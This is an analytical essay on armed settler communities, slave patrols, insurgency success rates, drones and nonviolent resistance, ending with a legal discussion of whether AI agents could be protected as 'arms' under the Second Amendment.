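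In December 1675, during King Philip's War, about 1,000 militiamen from three colonies attacked the Narragansett in their winter fort and killed hundreds. The English lost about 70 men. Massachusetts had promised its soldiers land as well as wages, but it didn't grant the land for more than 50 years, and then mostly to their heirs. Connecticut and Massachusetts elected their own governors, so no royal official there could restrain the colonies.

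Virginia's royal governor, William Berkeley, wanted to build forts and protect the tribes that were at peace with the colony, but many frontier settlers wanted to attack Native people in general. In May 1676 Nathaniel Bacon, a wealthy planter, led volunteers without Berkeley's permission against the Occaneechi, who had just helped him defeat another tribe. He then brought about 500 armed men to the capital and forced the assembly to give him a command. In the same session, armed commoners regained the vote for free men without land and won the right to keep Native people captured in the war as slaves for life.

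Bacon died of disease that October, and his rebellion collapsed. The crown annulled the assembly's laws, but a new assembly again let soldiers keep their Native captives. Bacon had been willing to arm some outsiders when he needed them. He had offered freedom to his opponents' servants and slaves, and some of them were among the last rebels to surrender.

### Slave patrols

In the slave colonies, armed white men most feared the slaves on their own farms. South Carolina set up slave patrols in 1704 and drew their members from the militia. Patrollers could search slaves' cabins for weapons and whip anyone they found travelling without a pass.

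In September 1739 about 20 enslaved men seized guns from a store near the Stono River and set out for Spanish Florida, where the governor offered freedom to runaways. Others joined them on the way, and the group killed more than 20 white people. Armed planters caught up with and defeated them the same day. The following year the legislature passed a new slave code, under which a white person who murdered a slave paid only a fine. Men who owned no slaves also had to serve in the patrols, so the state made poorer white men help protect richer men's property.

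### The Boer commandos

The Dutch East India Company governed the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, and did not want to pay for a frontier army. *A total extinction confidently hoped for* (Adhikari, 2010) describes how the company left most of the fighting to commandos, mounted militias of frontier farmers. The farmers elected their officers and brought their own guns and horses, while the company supplied powder and shot. A local official could call out a commando and report to his superiors afterwards.

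The commandos' main enemies were the San, hunter-gatherers who raided livestock after farmers had taken their water and hunting grounds. In 1774 the largest commando, with about 250 men, killed 503 San and captured 239, while one settler died. Farmers used captives as forced labourers, and from 1775 they could legally hold captured children until the age of 25.

The San were armed too, but their poisoned arrows were accurate only to about 70 metres, while a musket was effective at more than twice that distance. They stole some guns but had no steady supply of gunpowder.

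Many farmers disliked serving and sent a servant instead. Some commandos consisted mostly of Khoikhoi, herders who had themselves lost their land to the settlers. They received a smaller share of the spoils, but the historian Nigel Penn suggests that many thought it safer to join a commando at low rank than to face one unarmed.

The company at first told commandos to spare peaceful San. In 1777 it authorised commandos to kill San wherever they met them. Adhikari regards this mainly as approval of what the commandos were already doing. In 1792 the company tried to reduce the killing by paying for live captives, and some farmers began hunting San for the reward. Incomplete records from one frontier district list at least 2,504 San killed in the last decade of Dutch rule. De Prada-Samper notes that scholars accept that thousands died but disagree about whether to call this genocide.

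Britain took the colony in 1795 and tried to stop the massacres, but it failed to protect the San while settlers went on taking their land. According to *The British and the 'Bushmen'* (2013), the San were worse off by 1828 than they had ever been.

### California's paid volunteers

California became a state in 1850 with a constitution that gave white men the vote whether or not they owned property. A law of the same year, which Legends of America quotes, barred courts from convicting a white man on an Indian's testimony and let settlers take custody of Indian children. *California Indian Servitude under U.S. Rule* cites an estimate that settlers sold about 20,000 Native Californians or placed them in legal bondage between 1850 and 1863.

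California settlers could petition the governor for a militia. In January 1851, after residents of Mariposa County complained of Indian attacks, Governor John McDougal asked a sheriff to raise 100 men, according to a letter in the California State Archives. Earlier that month, his predecessor, Peter Burnett, had told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct.

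California paid the volunteers. It spent $843,573 on expeditions against Indians in the 1850s, nearly a third of it on those in Mariposa and Monterey, according to accounts in the California State Military Museum's *California and the Indian Wars*. In 1854 Congress agreed to repay the state up to about $924,000. According to a passage quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, paying for past attacks encouraged new ones because men enlisted for the money.

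The historian Benjamin Madley estimates in *An American Genocide* (2016) that vigilantes, militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 California Indians from 1846 to 1873. Wikipedia's *California genocide* article lists other estimates, ranging from no more than 2,000 to about 4,500. The Native population fell by about 120,000 over roughly the same period, so even Madley's figures would account for only 8 to 13 per cent of the decline. Most of the others died of disease or hunger, which settlers made worse by driving people off their land.

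The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* reports that Madley calls California's elected officials "the primary architects of annihilation" because state and federal governments provided the laws and money for decades. But in his lower count, vigilantes did about two-thirds of the killing. Most of the killers were therefore not on the government's payroll, and the near certainty that no court would punish them may have mattered more than wages.

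### Whether settler self-rule made the killing worse

The sociologist Michael Mann writes in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005) that "the more settlers controlled colonial institutions, the more murderous the cleansing." By ethnic cleansing he means one ethnic group removing another from a place the first group claims as its own. He does not think democracies usually commit mass murder, and he considers stable democracies less likely to do so than other governments.

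Mann (2000), in *Democracy and Ethnic War*, explains why settlers might treat Native people worse than kings did. Where settlers wanted land and had little use for Native labour, they gained by removing the inhabitants. They also claimed to rule in the name of "the people", which gave them a reason to define the people in a way that excluded the inhabitants. A distant king made no such claim, and missionaries wanted converts. Mann argues that in California the killing increased as soon as American settlers took over. According to the California State Military Museum, a committee of the state legislature likewise reported that settlers had killed more Indians in Mendocino in four months of 1860 than the Spanish and Mexicans had in a century.

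Critics have mostly attacked Mann's wider claim that ethnic cleansing is the dark side of democracy. In *Democracy's Graveyards*, Riley points out that authoritarian governments carried out the genocides of the Armenians, the Jews and the Tutsi. Riley adds that tsarist armies deported the Circassians from the Caucasus in the 1860s, which shows that an autocracy could clear land just as ruthlessly. Shaw's *Review of Mann, The Dark Side of Democracy, for Sociology, 2006* argues that genocide generally grows out of war, and that settlers were armed everywhere and often at war with Native peoples. A statistical study, *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2003), gives each side some support, finding that democracies committed fewer mass atrocities than autocracies but that more people died in atrocities in settler colonies.

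Another weakness in Mann's comparison of empires is that something other than self-rule could explain much of the contrast. The Spanish conquered dense farming societies in Mexico and needed local allies and workers, while English settlers usually wanted to farm the land themselves. Population losses do not settle the question either. Mann told Armoudian in an interview that the death rate was lower under Spain than in the United States, where he put it at about 97 per cent. But his article gives losses of around 95 per cent for most colonised regions of the Americas, and disease caused most of the deaths.

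Local control of armed force may have mattered more than the vote. The Cape's frontier farmers did not elect the colony's government, but they ran their own commandos and killed on a scale one would expect of a settler democracy under Mann's theory. When settlers wanted the land, self-rule probably made the violence worse because it removed one of the few authorities that might have stopped them.

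How equally a community shares its weapons does not indicate how safe unarmed people are. The San and many Native Americans did have weapons, but they had far fewer guns than the settlers and no court that would take their side.

### Slavery and the Second Amendment

Mann also writes that the main original purpose of the Second Amendment was to kill Indians, but he offers no evidence from the debates over its adoption. A better-known dispute concerns slavery. *The Hidden History of the Second Amendment* (Bogus, 1998) argues that James Madison wrote the amendment to assure the Southern states that Congress would not disarm the militias they used to control slaves.

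The Constitution gave Congress the power to arm the militia. At Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, Patrick Henry and George Mason warned that Congress might use this power to leave the militia without weapons, and Bogus reads this as an accusation that Madison had endangered slavery. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial and that Madison never said he wrote the Second Amendment to protect slavery. His later book, *Madison's Militia*, also stresses how badly militias fought in the Revolutionary War, which, according to Publishers Weekly, he takes as a sign that the founders valued them for something other than national defence. The historian Carol Anderson took up the argument in *The Second* (2021), calling the amendment a bribe to the slave states.

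Halbrook (2022), the gun-rights lawyer who also wrote about Nazi Germany, replies that the Second Amendment descends from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which had nothing to do with American slavery. Vermont protected the right to bear arms in 1777, in the same constitution that banned adult slavery. The Tenth Amendment Center adds that the Southern states the amendment was supposedly meant to reassure had already ratified the Constitution, and that South Carolina and Georgia had not asked for such an amendment.

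The objection about timing is fairly weak, because Madison still had to satisfy voters in Virginia, where many people wanted amendments. A stronger objection to Bogus's argument is that in 1789 the Senate rejected an amendment, proposed by Virginia, that would have let each state arm its own militia if Congress failed to do so. That amendment would have directly addressed Henry and Mason's complaint. Slavery probably influenced some Southern supporters of the Second Amendment, but the evidence does not show that it was Madison's main reason.

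### When excluded people armed themselves

Outsiders should have been safer if their attackers had more to fear. In *Firearms and Lynching*, Makowsky and Warren (2022) tested this for Black Southerners between 1913 and 1950. They had no reliable records of gun ownership, so they measured access by the share of suicides that involved a gun. Their sample covers 335 state-years across ten former Confederate states, with an average of 2.16 lynchings of Black people per state-year.

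A simple correlation between Black people's access to guns and lynchings could mislead, because people may buy guns when they feel threatened, and the most violent states may also have disarmed Black residents most thoroughly. Makowsky and Warren therefore looked at how changes in national gun prices affected Black people's access to guns in states with pistol bans or many white police officers. A fall of one standard deviation in access led to about 1.4 more lynchings a year. The bans and the additional white officers had no comparable effect on white people's access.

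This is good evidence that guns gave some protection, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Suicides are a rough measure of gun ownership, and the method assumes that these price changes affected lynching only through Black people's access to guns.

Armed defence could also end in disaster. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, about 75 armed Black men went to the courthouse to prevent a lynching. After someone fired a shot, white crowds attacked the Black district of Greenwood, burned about 35 blocks and killed perhaps as many as 300 people. The police had deputised many of the attackers, and the authorities then interned thousands of Black residents.

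In 1964 Black men in Jonesboro, Louisiana, many of them veterans, founded the Deacons for Defense and Justice after police escorted a Ku Klux Klan motorcade through their neighbourhood. The Deacons guarded homes and civil rights workers. In July 1965 a Deacon in Bogalusa shot and wounded a white man during an attack on a march. That month the federal government took both the local Klan and the police chief to court.

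The historian Lance Hill argues in *The Deacons for Defense* (2004) that fear of an armed conflict pushed Washington to act. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and national publicity also gave it reasons to act. The Deacons had a government above the local police that was willing to intervene, which Black Mississippians had lacked in 1875.

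## Whether lightly armed populations can resist a modern army

The Deacons could hope that Washington would restrain the local police. People who resist a national army usually have no higher authority to turn to, and they face aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles. In his essay *Science, Liberty and Peace* (1947; first published in the United States in 1946), the English novelist Aldous Huxley concluded that violent revolt had become hopeless. He thought that in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, a sporting gun was a match for a soldier's musket and a barricade could protect rebels from cavalry and cannon, but that tanks, flame-throwers and bombers had since "made nonsense of the old techniques of popular revolt". Like Orwell, he worried about weapons that only governments could afford, but he also proposed nonviolent resistance as a remedy.

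Huxley made the uprisings of 1848 sound easier than they were. In June of that year, the French army turned artillery on the barricades of Paris and crushed the revolt in four days. He was also too pessimistic about later conflicts, since lightly armed forces outlasted the French in Algeria and both the Soviet Union and the United States in Afghanistan.

None of those forces destroyed the opposing army. An armed population might try to defeat an army in battle, to inflict enough losses on a foreign occupier that it leaves, or to deter its own government from using the army against it. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. People who cite Vietnam or Afghanistan to argue that American gun owners could restrain the federal government are using wars against foreign powers as evidence about resisting a home government.

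### How insurgents can lose battles and still win

Insurgents usually give up ground when the army arrives and return when it leaves. They attack patrols, supply convoys and local officials, and avoid large battles. They can lose most of their fights as long as they survive, while the army has to keep paying to guard roads, towns and its own bases.

Suppose an occupier values victory at V, has a chance p of achieving it, and spends c a year on the war. The longest war worth fighting, in years, is

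p × V / c

If victory is worth 100 (V), the chance of winning is 60 per cent (p) and each year of war costs 5 (c), the war is worth fighting for up to 12 years. If insurgents double the yearly cost and halve the chance of victory, that limit falls to 3 years. But a home government that expects to lose everything if it is overthrown might value victory at 1,000, which would raise the original limit to 120 years. *The Proverbial Contest* (Small Wars Journal, 2007) explains the political scientist Andrew Mack's argument that great powers lose small wars because the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not. Rebels lose that advantage when their opponents are also fighting for survival and have no other country to go home to.

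An army also has to find its enemies. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 adults, 100 are fighters. If soldiers suspect 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else, and arrest all their suspects, they will hold 90 fighters and 495 innocent people. If local informants help them reduce that 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, they will arrest only about 50 innocent people, and nearly two-thirds of their prisoners will be fighters. Without that help, the army must either leave most suspects alone or make enemies of their families.

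The state's weak point is therefore its need for cooperation, including from clerks, interpreters, drivers and taxpayers. Insurgents undermine that cooperation partly by winning sympathy and partly by killing people who help the government, much as the Camerons hanged a suspected informer. Small arms are well suited to the violent method, since a rifle that is useless against a tank can still frighten a village official. Weapons that make a population hard to govern can also be used to dominate it.

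### How often insurgents have won

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, compiled data on 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005. In each, the rebels used guerrilla methods and the fighting caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. They counted the state as the winner if it made no political concessions.

| | State victories before the First World War | State victories after it |
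|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

States thus did worse after they acquired the weapons that Huxley thought had ended popular revolt. Lyall and Wilson blame this partly on the weapons. Nineteenth-century armies took their food and fodder from the people around them, often brutally, and learned a lot about local quarrels and loyalties in the process. Mechanised armies bring their supplies with them and travel in vehicles, so they learn less about the local population, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". In wars after 1917, the estimated chance of a state victory was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised armies than for the least mechanised, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 per cent.

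They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The less mechanised division, the 101st, gathered better intelligence. But it was based around Mosul, while the heavier 4th Infantry Division was in Saddam Hussein's home region, where it could expect less cooperation however its soldiers travelled.

Mechanisation is not a complete explanation, because too much else changed after the First World War. Nineteenth-century empires had willing local allies, patient publics at home and few foreign rivals prepared to arm rebels in their colonies. Later empires lost most of these advantages. Lyall and Wilson's own estimates also fit this political explanation. Substantial foreign support for the insurgents cut the state's chance of winning by 87 per cent, and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 per cent. Mountains, often thought to favour guerrillas, made no detectable difference.

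*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no link between how mechanised an army was and how many civilians it killed in conflicts between 1989 and 2016, though one might expect mechanised armies to kill more civilians if they cannot tell them from fighters. Rebels did kill more civilians when they faced more mechanised armies. Mehrl's explanation is that armoured vehicles make an army stronger but less well informed, and that rebels under pressure use more force to keep civilians in line.

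Lyall and Wilson count partial concessions separately from defeat, so a state that fails to win outright in their data has not necessarily been overthrown. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) examined 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 and found that governments won 66 per cent of the guerrilla wars and rebels won 11 per cent. In conventional civil wars, where both sides had heavy weapons and there were clear front lines, rebels won about 40 per cent and governments won 38 per cent.

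The two studies count guerrilla wars differently, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about them. Balcells and Kalyvas classify a war by how the two sides were fighting when it ended, so a war in which the guerrillas had grown into a regular army counts as conventional. Lyall and Wilson still call such a war an insurgency if the guerrilla phase was longer. They also include many wars against foreign occupiers, who can leave. Together the results suggest that rebels who remain lightly armed seldom overthrow a government that stays and fights, and that their best chance is to become a regular army. Balcells and Kalyvas warn that a second dataset only partly supported their results on who wins, which makes those results weaker than their others.

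Guerrilla war also endangers the population it is meant to free. Balcells and Kalyvas estimate the probability of severe violence against civilians at 12 per cent in guerrilla wars and 5 per cent in conventional ones, with other factors held at their averages.

### Foreign help and internal discipline

Record wrote in *The American Way of War* (2006) that "few if any insurgencies" had won without outside help. His book *Beating Goliath*, which studied eleven wars from the American Revolution to Iraq, also concluded that the stronger side usually wins. Eleven well-known wars are too few to establish a rule, and most insurgencies that failed early never became well known.

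In *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Ben Connable and Martin Libicki used a larger sample of 89 insurgencies. Among conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about 67 per cent of the time, while those whose sponsor had completely withdrawn won 20 per cent. By contrast, the Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016) reports an analysis, also of 89 cases, in which outside support was not a primary driver of success.

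Foreign governments probably prefer to back rebels who already look likely to win and abandon those who look likely to lose, so simply comparing rebels with and without foreign support would exaggerate its benefit. Support probably still makes a real difference, because even people who already own rifles need somewhere to rest, medical care and a steady supply of ammunition. RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001) lists safe havens, money, political backing and direct military help as the most useful forms of support.

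Connable and Libicki also found that insurgencies with a unified hierarchy did better than loose networks, and that insurgencies rarely succeeded in urbanised, middle-income countries. Both findings suggest that scattered gun owners in a rich country would be unlikely to defeat its army.

Political scientist Stephen Biddle interviewed 137 people involved in wars in five countries. In *Nonstate Warfare*, he argues that what a group has at stake and its political institutions influence how it fights more than its weapons do. His main example, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle*, is the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In 2006 it held ground against an Israeli offensive, as a regular army would, and inflicted unexpectedly heavy losses. Hezbollah had guided anti-tank missiles, but it also had an elected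 leadership council and officers whose authority came from their posts rather than their personalities.

Hezbollah is a poor model for an armed citizenry because Iran had trained and supplied it for more than 20 years, and few of its Lebanese neighbours had any control over it. Its later defeat also supports the idea that information matters more than firepower. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the organisation, and in September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of its pagers, then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in an air strike ten days later.

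### Afghanistan

When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, some Afghans fought back with rifles that dated from British India. They soon had far better weapons. The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for most of them, China sold many, and Pakistan delivered them and gave the rebels a refuge across the border. From 1986 the Americans also sent Stinger missiles, which forced Soviet helicopter pilots to fly more cautiously. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died before the last units left in February 1989.

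The communist government the Soviets left behind survived for another three years. It had Soviet money, fuel and weapons, and it held the main cities against rebels who were good at ambushes but bad at capturing defended towns. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the aid stopped. The rebel factions then fought one another for Kabul and destroyed much of it.

The Taliban had less outside help against the Americans after 2001, but they again had a refuge in Pakistan. Their homemade bombs killed more American soldiers than any other weapon. Some 2,400 American service members died in 20 years, far fewer than in Vietnam, and the Taliban never captured a large American base. In February 2020 the United States agreed to leave anyway. The Afghan army and police had lost more than 60,000 men, and they depended on American air support and on foreign contractors to maintain their aircraft. When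 this support ended, the government's forces collapsed, often after local deals with the Taliban. Kabul fell on 15 August 2021.

The Panjshir valley, north of Kabul, offers an unusually good comparison of resistance with and without outside supply. In the 1980s Ahmad Shah Massoud's fighters held out there against repeated Soviet offensives. In September 2021 his son tried to hold the valley against the Taliban, with similar terrain and plenty of rifles but no foreign sponsor or open supply route. He lost its main towns within weeks. Supply was a large difference between the two campaigns but not the only one, because the Taliban had captured American equipment and, unlike the Soviets, faced no pressure to go home.

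Lightly armed fighters have been most effective at wearing down occupying armies. Even so, the Afghans needed foreign help against the Soviet Union and a refuge from the Americans, and neither victory made ordinary people free. The Taliban searched homes in Kabul for weapons in early 2022. They still rule in 2026 and bar girls from school after about age 12.

### Myanmar's resistance and the army's reply

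Myanmar's army seized power from an elected government on 1 February 2021. Hundreds of thousands of people protested peacefully, and doctors, teachers and railway workers went on strike. Soldiers and police killed several hundred protesters in the next three months.

The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, had estimated that civilians in Myanmar owned only 1.6 guns per 100 people. The first armed resisters used homemade bombs and hunting muskets made by village smiths. Some built the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun made mostly of 3D-printed plastic and metal parts from hardware shops. Its designer had chosen parts that most gun laws do not control. The printed guns were slow to make and far inferior to army rifles, but a small group could use one in an ambush and take better weapons from the soldiers they killed.

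The new fighters had help that isolated gun owners would lack. About 20 ethnic armed groups had been fighting the state in the borderlands, some for decades, and several trained recruits from the cities. Resistance fighters also bought commercial drones and adapted them to drop small bombs. The army completely controlled the air at higher altitudes, but at first it had little defence against the drones.

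In October 2023 three ethnic armies in Myanmar began a joint offensive near the Chinese border. They used large numbers of drones to drive soldiers out of hilltop posts, and in August 2024 they captured a regional military headquarters at Lashio. Another regional headquarters, in the western state of Rakhine, fell that December. At about that time the BBC estimated that the army fully controlled only 21 per cent of the country. Rebels who had started out lightly armed could now defeat an army in battle, but experienced ethnic armies with military rifles, artillery and their own officers won the largest victories, and 3D-printed guns contributed little to them.

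The army responded by bombing towns and villages it could not hold. In April 2023 an air strike on a gathering in the village of Pazigyi killed more than 150 people. In 2024 the army began conscripting about 5,000 men a month. It bought drones and jamming equipment from abroad, set up its own drone units, and sent soldiers on motorised paragliders to drop bombs on places without air defences.

China did at least as much to change the war. It tolerated the offensive at first, partly because one of the rebel armies promised to shut down scam centres that targeted Chinese citizens. Once Myanmar's army looked in danger of collapse, China closed border crossings and put pressure on the rebels' leaders. One ethnic army handed Lashio back in April 2025. That August the United Wa State Army, the strongest of the ethnic forces and a source of weapons for the others, told its allies that Chinese pressure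 had forced it to stop supplying them. By October Myanmar's army had retaken the towns along the road from Mandalay to Lashio.

The army then held an election in stages between December 2025 and January 2026. It excluded the party that had won in 2020, no voting took place in much of the country, and the army's party won easily. In early 2026 the army had the initiative in the centre and north-east, while the Arakan Army still held 14 of Rakhine's 17 townships. The resistance had survived for five years, which few people expected in 2021, but it was further from overthrowing the government than at the end of 2024.

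### What cheap drones have changed

The war in Ukraine has made Huxley's assumption that only governments could have effective aircraft out of date. A soldier steering a small drone by its camera can destroy a tank that costs several million dollars, and the drone costs about $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones missed their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill.

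If 70 per cent of drones miss, it takes more than three on average to score one hit. They still cost far less than a tank, but an army needs an enormous supply. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024. Both sides also kept changing radio frequencies to avoid jamming, and then began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Producing and adapting drones in this way takes factories, engineers and trained crews, and most of the parts come from China.

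Drones therefore help insurgents most before the government learns to use them. In Myanmar that took about two years. Afterwards the resistance still had weapons it would have lacked in Huxley's time, but the army had more of them and still had its jets. Drones probably do more to restore the balance between a small state and a large one than between citizens and their own government.

### Whether armed citizens deter their own government

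Deterrence is hard to observe, because a government that decides against a coup or a crackdown leaves little evidence of its reasons. But if privately owned guns were a strong deterrent, countries with many of them should tend to be freer. The Small Arms Survey estimated that civilians owned 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms at the end of 2017. The table compares some of its national estimates, in guns per 100 people, with the 2025 ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties.

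| | Rated "free" | Rated "not free" |
|---|---|---|
| Many guns | United States 120.5, Finland 32.4, Switzerland 27.6 | Yemen 52.8, Iraq 19.6, Saudi Arabia 16.7 |
| Few guns | Netherlands 2.6, Japan 0.3, South Korea 0.2 | Myanmar 1.6, Eritrea 0.4, North Korea 0.3 |

These countries were chosen to show that every combination exists, so they cannot show how arms and freedom are related on average. The estimates are also rough where governments keep poor records. But the examples disprove any simple rule that armed populations are free or that unarmed ones are not. A serious comparison would also have to account for wealth, courts and competitive elections.

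Iraq is a more direct test. Many Iraqi households owned guns under Saddam Hussein, who ruled for 24 years. In March 1991, after his defeat in Kuwait, rebels helped by defecting soldiers took most of the country's provinces. Loyal units then attacked them with tanks and helicopters and killed tens of thousands of people. Guns had made the uprising easier to start, but they did not deter the government from crushing it or enable the rebels to defend themselves against helicopters. Myanmar's generals were not deterred from their coup either, even though the ethnic armies already had tens of thousands of experienced fighters.

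Armed citizens have sometimes made officials back down on a small scale. In April 2014 federal agents in Nevada began to seize the cattle of Cliven Bundy, a rancher who had refused for 20 years to pay grazing fees on public land. Hundreds of supporters gathered, some with rifles, and the agents released the cattle because their superiors thought keeping them was not worth the bloodshed. Two years later Bundy's sons led an armed occupation of a wildlife refuge in Oregon. The authorities waited, then arrested the leaders on a road and shot one man dead. A government fighting to stay in power would have more to lose by backing down than the officials in Nevada did, so I would put little weight on private guns as a deterrent in the cases where people would need them most.

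### Resistance without weapons

Huxley wanted people to resist in ways that made technological superiority irrelevant. His model was *satyagraha*, the disciplined non-cooperation that Gandhi had organised in South Africa and India. He thought it could also work in Europe, and cited the Germans who had refused to work for the French occupiers of the Ruhr in 1923, although that campaign broke down. Strikers and insurgents both deprive a government of the cooperation it needs, but people who cannot or will not fight can still join a strike.

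In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government or free a territory. By their count, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attributed the difference mainly to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns, which more people will join because they do not have to kill or live in hiding.

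Both kinds of revolution have since succeeded less often. According to figures from Chenoweth in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent revolutions used to succeed about twice as often as violent ones and now succeed about four times as often, even though their own success rate has fallen by more than a third. Among the narrower group of mass movements that demanded democracy, the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard, where Chenoweth works, estimates that about 90 per cent have been defeated since 2010.

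*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) attributes the decline to smarter repression and to weaknesses in the movements themselves. Many recent movements have relied on street demonstrations, although strikes and boycotts often do more damage to a regime, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). In addition, 96 nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s, up from 60 in the decade before, and some of the newer ones may have had little chance from the start.

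The claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed far more often than violent ones is now in serious doubt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) repeated and extended the original analysis and found the estimates unstable. It found no clear basis in the data for a large nonviolent advantage, but also no evidence that nonviolence backfires. One difficulty is that people often take up arms only after peaceful protest has failed, as they did in Myanmar, so violent campaigns may face the most ruthless governments. A difference in success rates could then reflect the opponents more than the methods.

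Huxley admitted that nonviolence might fail against such governments, but he thought the result would be no worse than a failed armed revolt. Figures in the Peace Science Digest partly support him. Between 1955 and 2013, governments carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones. Part of that gap must come from differences between the governments they opposed. Even so, 92 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence.

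## Proposals for a legal right to own an AI agent

Americans have a constitutional right to own guns whether or not those guns deter tyrants, and several writers and legislators want similar protection for AI. The closest so far is a 2025 Montana law that protects private ownership and use of computers and software, including AI. Other advocates look to the US Constitution, mainly its protections for arms, speech and property.

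### The right to arms from 1689 to 2024

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 allowed Protestants to have arms for their defence "suitable to their conditions and as allowed by law". Parliament had accused James II of disarming Protestants while Catholics were armed. The clause restrained the king but left Parliament free to decide what the law allowed.

The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, has no such exception. It opens with "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and continues "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms, shall not be infringed". On the militia reading, the opening words limit the right to people serving in an organised militia, while on the individual reading they only give a reason for a right that belongs to everyone.

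The Supreme Court leaned towards the militia reading in *United States v. Miller* (1939). Jack Miller and another man had taken an unregistered sawn-off shotgun across a state line. The Court let the prosecution continue because it had no evidence that such a gun had a reasonable relationship to the efficiency of a militia. Taken literally, this test would favour military weapons over guns useful only at home. The justices heard only the government's side because no lawyer appeared for Miller.

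In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court adopted the individual reading by five votes to four and struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. It held that the right centres on self-defence and covers weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that governments might ban military rifles such as the M-16, and that small arms would be of little use against bombers and tanks. He thought these facts could not change the meaning of the right, so its protection does not depend on gun owners being able to resist a modern army.

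After *Heller*, most lower courts weighed the burden on gun owners against public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). If the Second Amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court explained that a modern law doesn't have to match an old one exactly, but must be based on the same principles. By eight votes to one, it upheld a federal law that disarms people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders.

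### Whether an AI agent could be an "arm"

For the Second Amendment to cover an AI agent, the agent would first have to be a weapon. In *Heller*, the Court relied on eighteenth-century dictionaries, one of which defined arms as "weapons of offence, or armour of defence". An agent that claims benefits or follows school board meetings is not a weapon, but one that controls physical force comes much closer. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2022) expects military AI to reach consumers, as many other military technologies have. He imagines home security systems that identify a threat before using force, and drones that guard their owners outdoors.

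An agent that protects its owner's computer from intruders is a harder case. A lawyer could compare it to armour, but would have to persuade a court that remote data theft is the kind of confrontation the amendment covers.

The weapon must also be "bearable", and in *Heller* the Court took "bear" to mean "carry". Some scholars and judges have concluded that the amendment protects only weapons a person can carry by hand. In *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, Terzian (2013) argued that *Heller* created no such rule and that the Constitution offers little basis for one. He did not think robotic weapons were protected arms yet, but saw no legal obstacle to their becoming so.

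Terzian's second argument applies even if a robot is not an arm. In *Ezell v. City of Chicago* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a right to own a gun implies a right to practise with it at a firing range. Terzian infers that the amendment also protects other things that support self-defence, including hiring a human or robot bodyguard. This might cover a guard drone, but would be hard to extend to an agent that handles its owner's taxes. Where the agent runs matters too. Someone can at least keep and carry an open-weight model on a laptop, while a customer of Meta would hold little more than a password to an agent on the company's servers.

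Being new would not disqualify an agent from Second Amendment protection. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected a state court's reasoning that stun guns had no protection because they did not exist in the eighteenth century. The requirement of common use is a more serious obstacle, because few people yet use an AI system for self-defence. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of Americans said they used AI to find information, but that makes chatbots common only as reference tools.

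Justice Stephen Breyer objected in his *Heller* dissent that this test gives legislators a reason to ban a dangerous new self-defence weapon immediately, because they may lose the power to do so once it becomes popular. A government that restricted advanced agents from the day of their release could keep them out of common use and therefore outside the amendment's protection.

Finally, the agent must not be "dangerous and unusual". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Caetano* that a weapon loses protection only if it is both, and he considered stun guns common enough because about 200,000 civilians owned one. The most powerful AI models are nearly always unusual when they first appear, but may be common a year later. The test would tend to protect older agents and leave the newest open to a ban, so it would do little to help citizens keep up with the state.

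Even an agent that met all these conditions could face regulation. Under *Bruen* and *Rahimi*, the government would look for old laws with a similar purpose. In 1784, for example, New York barred people in the city from keeping more than 28 pounds of gunpowder at home because of the risk of fire. A government lawyer might compare this to a limit on how much compute a household may use. *Rahimi* could also support taking agents away from people whom a court had found dangerous.

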